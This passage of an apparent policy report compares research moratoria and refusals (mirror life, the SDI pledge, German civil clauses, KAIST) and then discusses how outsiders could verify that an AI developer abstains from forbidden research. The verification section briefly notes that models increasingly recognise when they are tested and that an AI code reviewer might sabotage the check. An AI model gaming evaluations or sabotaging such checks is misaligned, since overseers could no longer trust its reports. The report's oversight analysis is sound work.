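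The idea that mirror life might be dangerous was around long before the 2024 warning. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter that told would-be creators of life to consider such problems "in detail before getting started". The European Union, the United States and China still funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The 2024 warning offered much more detailed evidence. It was also more credible because some of the people who signed it had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them recall in Think Global Health. They could hardly have wanted to hold back a rival field.

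Their proposal is unusually clear about what it rules out and what it allows. Under it, nobody should create a mirror bacterium or any other mirror organism, and funders should announce that they won't support attempts to do so. Nor should anyone make a complete set of mirror genes, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. Scientists may still make individual mirror molecules, which could become drugs that last longer in the body, and most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue. The authors would reconsider given compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

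They also reject the solution that ended both earlier moratoria, which was to do the work in secure laboratories. Researchers could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might undo this safeguard, and laboratories have accidents. Someone else could also remove it on purpose, which would be much easier than building the first mirror cell. They would not accept any level of containment, because an organism that spread around the world could not be recalled.

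In response, several US funders have confirmed that they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, from Particle News, names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as one of these funders. It also reports that the US National Science Foundation had awarded two related grants in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, has called for laws against creating mirror organisms.

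Academies and international bodies have taken up the subject too. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The US National Academies held a workshop that September and published its proceedings in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, convened a working group to recommend ways to prevent mirror life. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before anyone can make such an organism.

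This activity is less independent than it looks. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, requested the National Academies workshop and provides staff support for the Carnegie group. Still, the activity shows that a few determined scientists can keep a danger on the agenda for two years after news coverage fades, which did not happen after the 1992 letter.

Hardly anyone openly argues for making mirror bacteria. When scientists met in 2025 to mark fifty years since Asilomar, nobody claimed that the benefits would outweigh the risks. People disagree more about how to restrict the research that leads to them. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop in the United States that discussed how safety rules could develop alongside the science instead of whether the work should happen at all. GESDA's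 *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports a panel where Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, warned that public stories can go further than the science and argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules.

The harder problem is where to set the limit. Two legitimate fields are involved, one making ever larger mirror molecules and the other learning to assemble ordinary cells from their parts. Ireland reports that by the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was warning that their combined progress could let someone build a mirror cell, even if neither field intended it. A strict limit would slow drug research and basic biology, while a loose one might leave only a short step to a mirror cell.

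Some of the authors had already decided against making mirror life before the announcement. The announcement changed funders' stated policies, but it is harder to say whether it has stopped any project. No group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but nobody could succeed soon anyway, and the authors think the benefits would be modest. The abstention has not yet been tested by a laboratory that is close to success and wants to finish. That test will probably come, because the UN board expects further progress to make the work cheaper and open it to more people. By then, potential misusers will have had years to hear about the idea. The authors accepted this attention hazard in order to warn everyone else.

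### How AI companies' circumstances differ

AI developers share only some of the conditions these biologists worked under. The table compares each field at the time of its announcement with frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could do the work** | Many laboratories, once they had the plasmids | A few dozen specialist groups | Nobody yet | A few companies |
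| **Who paid** | Mostly governments | Mostly governments | Governments and foundations | Mostly investors and customers |
| **Commercial stakes** | Almost none yet | Small | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Many billions of dollars |
| **How scientists defined the forbidden work** | By its ingredients | By its result | By the finished organism and two sets of parts | Seldom precisely |

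Agreement should be easier to reach in AI because there are fewer developers. Berg's committee had to persuade molecular biologists all over the world, most of whom it had never met, whereas the leaders of the frontier AI companies could all meet in one room. But biologists could see more of one another's work. Berg learned what other laboratories were planning because they had to ask for plasmids, while a frontier developer rarely needs to ask a competitor for anything.

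Funding is a larger difference. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research, and Cline lost grants when he broke them. Governments have far less of this power over companies that raise their own money. According to Cook-Deegan, the US government in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation after 1980, but the work continued in private clinics. In 1988 an agency of Congress concluded that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing the field. A ban on government funding for some kind of AI research would likewise affect universities much more than frontier developers.

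Cook-Deegan reports, however, that privately funded laboratories voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, even though NIH had no funding to withhold from them. He attributes general compliance with the rules first to concern about the hazards and then to fear that a breach would damage public trust and threaten the whole field. AI developers have similar reasons to worry about public trust, but each also has a great deal to lose by falling behind competitors.

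Commercial pressure can grow quickly. When the biologists agreed to their moratorium, no company depended on the work, and Boyer would not co-found Genentech for another two years. Less than three years after the letter, Goodman was discussing money and shares with Genentech while his laboratory held clones it was not supposed to have. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to a caution flag in a car race, under which drivers hold their positions for a few laps, something they accept more readily than a permanent limit on their engines.

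On this evidence, a developer will find it easiest to give up research before anyone has built a business on it. That may still be true of extended latent reasoning, if the four companies that told METR they did not use it were correct. It is no longer true of automated AI research, which companies already rely on to build their products. A developer that gave up that research would face commercial pressure closer to that of the insulin race than to what biologists faced in the summer of 1974.

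The wording of the biologists' announcements also suggests that an entry is easier to apply if it describes what the research involves rather than its results. A researcher in 1974 could check a planned experiment against the letter before starting, because its signatories had specified which kinds of DNA not to combine. The 2012 pause was harder to apply because it covered experiments "leading to" more transmissible viruses, and a scientist who alters a virus may not know whether it spreads more easily until the experiment is over. Larkspur could define latent reasoning by what it involves, for example by naming model designs that pass a rich internal state from one step to the next without producing text. It would struggle to do the same for recursive self-improvement, which people recognise mainly by its results.

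Precise wording can also fail by forbidding something its drafters never considered. In the 1980s and 1990s, many countries restricted changes to human DNA that children would inherit. Germany made such changes a crime, while the NIH committee announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals to make them. In 1995 researchers proposed treating an inherited disease by moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The child's descendants could inherit the change, but the method involved no gene splicing and raised few of the fears behind the restrictions. Cook-Deegan points out that the Americans could have allowed it by announcing a change of policy, while the Germans would have had to amend a criminal law.

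## What happened when scientists and universities refused military research?

The biologists who paused gene splicing and bird flu experiments expected to resume them once they were safe enough. Scientists who refuse military research usually object to its purpose, which no safety precaution can change, so they set no end date. This makes their refusals a better guide to how a negative research agenda might fare over decades. American physicists, German universities, Japan's national science council and AI researchers have all refused publicly, but there is much less evidence that they gave up any research.

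### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research programme that critics called Star Wars. In spring 1985 its officials began recruiting university scientists and received about 3,000 inquiries. An official briefing paper described the academic reaction as "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge.

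*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the text. The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that nobody could build a reliable defence for the whole population, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also expected secrecy to spread on campuses, because SDI officials conceded that any successful unclassified project might become classified. Finally, they argued that a researcher who privately opposed SDI but took its money would still lend it a university's name, at a time when the programme wanted prestigious institutions to help it win support in Congress.

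The pledge was easy to apply because it named a funder instead of a subject. A physicist could check compliance by looking at who was paying. But the pledge did not rule out any line of research, because the physicist could study the same lasers with someone else's money.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to boycott SDI research, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October, the organisers said nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed, according to a newspaper report quoted alongside the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985). Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments reached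 by a similar British pledge signed it.

Engineers were less willing to refuse. Physics Today reported that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the department's faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J.R. Shealy, a Cornell engineer who took the money, saw it as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals. Some opponents had wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but backed off. Cornell's vice-president for research believed they had realised that a ban would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Without a ban, signatories' colleagues could still apply for the money.

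Some signatories probably gave up grants they could have won, but nobody appears to have counted them. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, which is most of what physics departments do. Companies and government laboratories could do the rest. Scientists at those laboratories wrote their own letter to Congress criticising SDI, but they didn't promise to refuse its money. They had little control over who funded their work, so for some a pledge would have been close to a promise to resign. Meanwhile, SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research.

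Another weakness may have been that the organisers were asking physicists to refuse the part of the programme they minded least. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, respondents judged SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

The US government ended SDI in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The pledge may have helped make Congress sceptical, but too much else had changed by then to measure its effect.

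### Germany's civil clauses

A civil clause is a German university's commitment to do only civilian research. The University of Bremen adopted one in May 1986. Its academic senate rejected taking any part in research with a military use or aim. It also called on university members to refuse research topics and money that could serve armament, according to *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*, a collection of civil clauses by Hochschulen für den Frieden. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU party, counted about 60 universities with such clauses.

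In early 2012 journalists reported that the University of Bremen had done research paid for by the German defence ministry. According to the university's account, *University Rector Wilfried Müller Unequivocal on Civilian Clause*, its communications engineers worked from 2003 to 2006 as subcontractors to the space company OHB on a data transmission project, for which the university received some €100,000. The professors had reported the project correctly, and anyone could read the results. But the university had won €65 million in outside funding around that time, and nobody checked this project against its civilian clause. Müller, the rector, conceded that by 2012 such a project would have caused "intense debate".

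Müller had already ordered a search of the previous ten years for projects that might break the clause. It found more than ten contracts with arms companies, worth a total of about half a million euros, according to a document from the left-wing party Die Linke (2012). That is less than 1% of the €65 million, spread over about nine years. Bremen seems to have done very little work for arms companies, but the search could not show how much Bremen would have done without the clause. It could also easily have missed civilian-funded research that armies later found useful.

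The university had no way to punish a breach either. Müller told the academic senate that professors who broke the clause would face no consequences as employees. Streibl (2012), who supports the clause, agreed that a university cannot override constitutional rights, which in Germany include freedom of research. Other universities also had civil clauses that did not match their funding. Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014) recounts how Germans learned in November 2013 that the Pentagon had paid for research at several of their universities, including some with civil clauses.

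### Japan's three statements

The Science Council of Japan represents the country's roughly 840,000 researchers. In 1950, a year after its founding, it declared that scientists would never take part in research for war, out of remorse for their help in the Second World War. According to The Japan Times (2017), it renewed the commitment in 1967, after news broke that the US military had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. The new wording was broader. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) quotes the council as refusing research for the purpose of "war" in 1950 and research for "military purposes" in 1967. A scientist who thought radar prevented wars could accept the first version more easily than the second.

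In 2015 Japan's defence ministry started a fund for basic research on advanced civilian technology, open to universities. Its budget rose from ¥300 million that year to ¥11 billion in 2017, according to The Japan Times. The ministry tried to answer the obvious objections in advance. Under the terms Nishiyama lists, researchers could publish freely, the ministry would not classify their results, and its programme officers would not interfere in the research.

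The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both earlier commitments and objected that the fund existed to find ideas for future defence equipment. It also complained that defence officials, instead of outside experts, managed projects while they were under way. The statement asked each university to set up its own review of proposals that might serve military research, looking at their aims, methods and possible uses. It did not tell universities to refuse the money, so the decision was left to hundreds of separate institutions.

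Kyoto University adopted a policy against military research in 2018. The same year, Hokkaido University cited the council's statement when it gave up the rest of a grant from the fund, partway through a project on reducing the drag on ships' hulls. This is the clearest case here of an institution giving up money it already had. But university applications to the fund had dropped steeply in 2016, before the statement, so the council was only partly responsible for universities staying away. Applications have risen again in the 2020s. Companies and public research institutes, which the statement bound much less, took many of the grants.

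### KAIST and the pledge on autonomous weapons

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. *The Korea Times* wrote that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

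KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave an assurance in almost those words and said the university had never intended to build such weapons. The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

The boycott shows that outside pressure can quickly produce a public commitment, but it does not show that KAIST dropped any work. According to NDTV, the university said the centre would still study command systems, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, and object tracking and recognition. According to The Korea Times (2018), Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and said Shin's letter left some of his questions unanswered. KAIST also removed news of the centre's opening from its website. The boycotters had asked for an assurance, not for access to the centre, so they could not find out whether its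 plans had changed.

That July the Future of Life Institute announced a broader promise. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) said they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (2018) reported that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed at the launch, among them Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Its website now shows 5,218 signatures.

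The pledge included no reporting or inspection. Most signatories, such as university departments and scientific societies, had no plans to build weapons and gave up nothing by signing, so it's hard to find a weapon that went unbuilt because of the pledge. Its effect is better judged by the few signatories with the money and skill to build one, of whom Musk is the most conspicuous. *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (Bloomberg, February 2026) reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a secretive contest to build voice-controlled software for drone swarms. According to The Decoder, the contest's later phases include finding and attacking targets.

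Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* presents this as a reversal. It may be one, but the pledge concerns weapons that attack "without human intervention", and a person would give these drones spoken orders. Musk could say he had kept his word if an operator approved each target, but that claim would be much harder to defend if the operator only told the swarm to clear an area.

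### Would somebody else do the work anyway?

The usual argument against refusing is that the work then goes to less scrupulous people. When Walsh announced the KAIST boycott, he said the United States, China, Russia and Britain were already developing prototypes of autonomous weapons. A careful engineer who stays away from such a project cannot insist on a human check or report that a test went badly, and the engineer's replacement might do neither. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a version of this argument.

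The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known version of the problem in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. He also thought that a theory requiring George to ignore his deepest convictions rests on a misunderstanding of what it is to have convictions.

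This justifies an individual's refusal, but it is less useful to a company that publishes a negative research agenda to make the world safer. If a rival does the same research a month later, the company has avoided taking part but changed little else. The company therefore needs to show that refusing makes the work slower, more expensive or less respectable.

How much refusals delay a project depends on how many others can do the work. Suppose a project needs five specialist groups for three years, or 15 group-years of work. If 50 groups could do it and 30 refuse, the sponsor can still hire five of the remaining 20 and finish on time. If only eight groups could do it and five refuse, the remaining three will need five years. SDI was closer to the first case, since the sponsor could turn to engineers and companies. Frontier AI is closer to the second because it has only a handful of developers.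 But those developers are large and rich, and one that sees a rival hold back could hire more people to make up the missing work.

Refusal raises costs if employers have to pay more to recruit or risk losing staff. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to do it. Still, even if only a third of that 31% followed through, about a tenth of an employer's researchers would resign or threaten to.

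An employer could avoid much of that trouble by describing a project as navigation or supply planning, even if the software later helped to guide a weapon. In the same survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

The strongest part of the reply is that refusal can deny a program legitimacy, but only if the refusal is public. The American Physical Society observes in *Interface with the Public*, its teaching material on the SDI pledge, that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. A key reason for signing was to tell Congress and the public what the signers thought. Officials had been presenting academic interest as enthusiasm, which became harder when a long list of eminent physicists refused. Public criticism was evidently unwelcome to Donald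 Hicks, a Pentagon official, who told senators in 1985 that he was not particularly interested in giving department money to people who publicly rejected its aims, "even for basic research".

Public refusal can also pressure people who disagree. Jack Ruina was deeply worried about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues.

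How much legitimacy matters depends on who makes the decision. SDI needed money from Congress every year, so the opinion of physicists could matter. A frontier developer needs investors, customers and recruits, and the recruits probably care most about what other researchers think. A refusal by one AI company is therefore likely to affect its rivals' hiring sooner than their funding.

### How refusals wear away

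These refusals weakened, often while their original wording was still in force. None ended because the people who made them were persuaded that military research was harmless.

Vague terms cause some of the trouble. n-tv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) lists the University of Kassel as one of four universities in the state of Hesse with a civil clause. The university had committed itself to exclusively civilian purposes, but in autumn 2026 its leaders considered a draft without the word "civilian". Supporters of the change argued that nobody could clearly separate civilian from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the university's senate, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses and that what matters is the purpose of the research, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press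 release from staff who opposed the change.

Stache's test works when everyone involved has the same purpose. It would not have settled the Bremen dispute, where engineers wanted to understand data transmission and a defence ministry was paying for their work. *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the University of Kassel's senate voted on 4 November to change the university's civil clause, although 82% of the students who voted in a ballot had wanted to keep it.

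A new category of research can also make it harder for a university to state an existing refusal. In April 2026 the German Rectors' Conference (HRK, 2026) adopted a broad definition of "security-relevant research" that covers anything contributing to society's security and resilience. Flood forecasting and missile guidance could both qualify, so a university that wants to refuse only missile guidance has to make that distinction itself.

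New funding leads universities to reconsider the wording of their civil clauses. When critics attacked a chair in space technology funded by OHB, the University of Bremen's management defended it in *University Management Stands by OHB Endowed Professorship*, saying that the geopolitical situation had changed since the 1980s and that the university would seek to modify its civil clause. The senate nonetheless reaffirmed the clause almost unanimously in January 2012. Kassel's region has a large arms industry, which is expanding as Germany rearms, so its universities stand to gain more from military contracts than they did ten years ago.

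A promise made by one leader may mean little to the next. KAIST's assurance came from Shin personally, and by 2023 the university had a new president, Kwang-hyung Lee. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones* reports that KAIST began developing tiny military drones with the defence ministry that March. In July Lee opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to help unmanned military vehicles navigate rough ground and cope with radio jamming, according to the same newspaper's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Neither project necessarily breaks Shin's promise, since a vehicle can steer itself without choosing whom to shoot. But the promise was so narrow that KAIST could build most of the parts of an autonomous weapon without breaking it. Google went further and deleted its own language on weapons,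 with the support of Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge.

Governments can also pressure the body that made a refusal. In 2020 Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, declined to appoint six of the 105 members the Science Council had nominated. He did not explain why, so nobody can firmly tie the decision to military research. But according to *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*, a critical account from the Japan Forum for Strategic Studies, the argument that followed drew attention to the 2017 statement.

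Legislators can strengthen a refusal or cancel it. Five German states have written civil clauses into law, but Lower Saxony dropped its clause in 2002 and North Rhine-Westphalia did the same in 2019. Bavaria went further and banned civil clauses in July 2024. No Bavarian university had one at the time (Gössner 2024), so the ban was a way to prevent future refusals.

A trade union and many other complainants challenged the law. In March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down a duty to work with the army whenever the state's science ministry considered it necessary for national security, because only the federal parliament can make such a rule (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026). But the court rejected the complaint against the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible. At most, a university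 or faculty could claim that the ban violated its right to govern itself, and none was among the complainants. The ban therefore stands, though a university could still challenge it.

The judges added that the ban gives individual researchers more freedom, because a university can no longer stop them from letting armed forces use their results. A company would not face the objection that it restricts researchers' freedom, since it already decides what its employees work on.

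Bremen's clause has been state law since 2015, but it may not last much longer. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the CDU and FDP parties want to abolish it. So does the Green senator who first set out to make it law.

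## How can outsiders check that research is not being done?

One contract was enough to prove that the University of Bremen had done research for the German defence ministry. Proving that it had never done any would have meant examining every project the university ran and showing that none was missing from the list. An AI developer that publishes an abstention has the same difficulty. An outsider needs to find only one experiment to know that Larkspur is breaking its promise not to train latent-reasoning models. If Larkspur is keeping its promise, the outsider can become more confident of that by searching more places, but never certain.

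### What arms inspectors learned

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, but at about the time the treaty took effect, in 1975, it was expanding its weapons research through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

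Outsiders saw signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

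The treaty's wording made the programme harder to recognise. The treaty allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, and the same equipment can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon. Pasechnik's evidence was valuable because he knew what the work was for. An entry that forbids research "intended to" produce self-improving AI would leave an evaluator with a similar problem, since code that speeds up training looks the same whatever its author intends.

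Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but inspectors missed its secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb because they checked only what Iraq had declared. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly visited declared sites, where its checks of nuclear material were accurate and found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the programme, which was large. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency visited regularly, in buildings outside its routine inspections.

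In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. Countries that accept it must describe their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium. The agency also compares a country's declarations with satellite images, trade data and published science. If everything is consistent, it reports that it has found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities. That phrase describes the result of a search, and an evaluator who checks whether an AI developer has abstained from research should word its findings as carefully.

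South Africa shows how much cooperation helps. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It revealed the programme in 1993 and opened its sites and old operating records to the IAEA, which used them to check that the uranium the country had produced matched what it still held. A company that wants people to believe it is not doing certain research can open its own sites and records in the same way. Checking its claim would be harder, though, because most evidence of AI research is in records that the company itself keeps, rather than in a material like uranium that inspectors can weigh.

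### What AI research leaves behind

An AI experiment usually runs as a job on a cluster of chips. A program called a scheduler assigns the chips and can record who started the job, how many chips it used and for how long. A large training run is therefore hard to overlook in a complete log, but its size doesn't reveal what the researchers were testing. Measurements of power and memory use can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that most realistic definitions of forbidden research are more complicated than that distinction.

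Code is better evidence of what research is about. For instance, a latent-reasoning model needs code that carries its internal state forward, and a reviewer can look for that code. Experiment logs add the settings, the results and often the researcher's notes, which may reveal what the experiment was for.

Staff time is a fourth trace. Project lists, meeting notes and hiring plans show what people are working on, and staff can answer questions. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI research, so there are not many to keep track of. But AI systems are doing a growing share of the work, so a project can proceed with fewer human witnesses. These systems do give evaluators transcripts of what they did, and monitoring them raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

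The last trace is the finished model. If a model is much better than its developer's known methods and computing would explain, an evaluator has reason to ask why. Scher cautions that nobody can yet predict reliably how capable a model should be, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a surprising score can only prompt further investigation. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could also measure how much computation the model does before it writes anything. But neither test covers a prototype that the evaluator never receives. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly complains that outsiders have often run safety tests only on the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such tests miss problems that arose earlier in development.

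These traces are most useful in combination. Suppose Larkspur's scheduler shows that one team used 64 chips for three weeks, but the team's experiment log has no entry for those weeks. That proves nothing by itself, since researchers forget to write things down, but the evaluator can then ask the team what it used the chips for. The IAEA similarly compares a country's declarations with other evidence.

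### How small can an experiment be?

The less computing an experiment needs, the harder it is to find. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that anyone can download. For each innovation, he added up the computing used to train every model in the original paper and noted the hardware. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips that are now obsolete.

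About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Half would also have been possible under a cap of about 10<sup>21</sup> total calculations, the number it took to train GPT-2. Eight H100s at full speed could do that many in about a day and a half. Nine of the innovations needed almost no calculation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could know that the answers would match without training a model.

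Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s too small for any known method to find reliably if it could be anywhere in the world. That is a serious problem for a treaty but a smaller one when checking a company that cooperates, because even an eight-chip job should appear in the company's scheduler log. The job would still be hard to pick out from all the others, since a project that used eight of a company's 100,000 chips would account for only 0.008% of its computing.

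Barnett's figures cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and any later tests of whether an idea still worked in larger models. They also exclude methods that closed companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep to themselves, and everything developers do to a model after its initial training. Computing requirements also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

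Testing an idea at scale already takes far more computing than inventing it. Scher cites engineers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Scher also cites a 2025 study that found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A developer therefore can't know from a small experiment whether latent reasoning would improve a frontier model. It would have to train a much larger model, and a training run of that size is hard to miss.

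Outsiders can check a promise not to train large latent-reasoning models much more easily than a promise not to explore the idea at all. A company that wants its abstention to be verifiable has a reason to state the two promises separately, so that doubts about small experiments don't undermine confidence in the promise about large models.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on AI research, in four groups. He wrote it with an international treaty in mind and does not say which research governments should forbid.

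| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| **Covert projects (8)** | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public emphasis on compliance by leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
| **Declared organisations (12)** | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; employee-monitoring software; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; attestations by several employees; pre-registered research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
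| **Use of declared chips (5)** | Review of training methods; monitoring of what AI models are asked to do; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| **Spread of dangerous tools (3)** | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 mainly prevent or discourage violations, and Scher marks them as useful but not verification in the usual sense. One of the five is educating researchers. This doesn't reveal a violation directly, but people who know the rules can report a breach or sign an accurate statement.

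A company cannot adopt many of the other methods by itself. Only states run spy agencies and issue search warrants, and checks on chip factories are useful only against research on better chips. Some methods don't work well yet. US intelligence agencies require lie-detector tests, for example, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best inside known organisations. He also warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive methods for surveillance or political repression.

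Larkspur has voluntarily published its decision not to do the research, so the most useful methods are those it can invite outsiders to apply. Six of these methods suit a cooperating company.

### Six checks for a company that cooperates

In automated code review, an AI system reads the company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and flags anything that may break the rules. The system can report its finding to the evaluator, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing the code. This protects trade secrets, and automation lets the check cover far more work than people could read. The evaluator needs evidence that the review runs every time it should, and that the reviewing system is competent and has no tendency to sabotage the check. Code review would miss work outside the files it receives and would struggle with any rule that depends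 on the purpose of the work.

Resident auditors work inside the company full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who attends meetings and talks to researchers can notice things that no list of documents would reveal, and can ask follow-up questions the same day. But a handful of auditors cannot follow everything that thousands of employees do, so they must choose where to look. They can also miss a project because nobody thought to mention it.

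An attestation is a signed statement by named people that something is or is not being done. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly declare that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations require few resources and give each signatory a reason to ask colleagues about their work before signing. But honest signatories can be unaware of forbidden research, and Scher says that attestations would not work against a highly competent adversary. A signature from the head of Larkspur's computing cluster would be more informative than one from someone in marketing.

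With pre-registration, researchers submit their plans before they start, as doctors do for clinical trials. Its main benefit is preventing accidental violations, because a researcher who hadn't realised that a design counted as latent reasoning would find out before running the experiment. It also makes violations easier to interpret. If the evaluator later finds forbidden work, either the evaluator approved a plan by mistake or somebody failed to register the work, which is itself a breach. Pre-registration would miss research whose results nobody predicted, which was also a weakness of the 2012 bird flu pause.

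Larkspur could also keep records, such as meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand them over on request. The evaluator could compare them with the products the company releases. The company could also regularly publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its code to guard against later alterations. Companies would probably accept this approach more readily than on-site auditors, but Scher considers it weaker evidence. The evaluator sees only what people recorded and has to know enough to request the right records.

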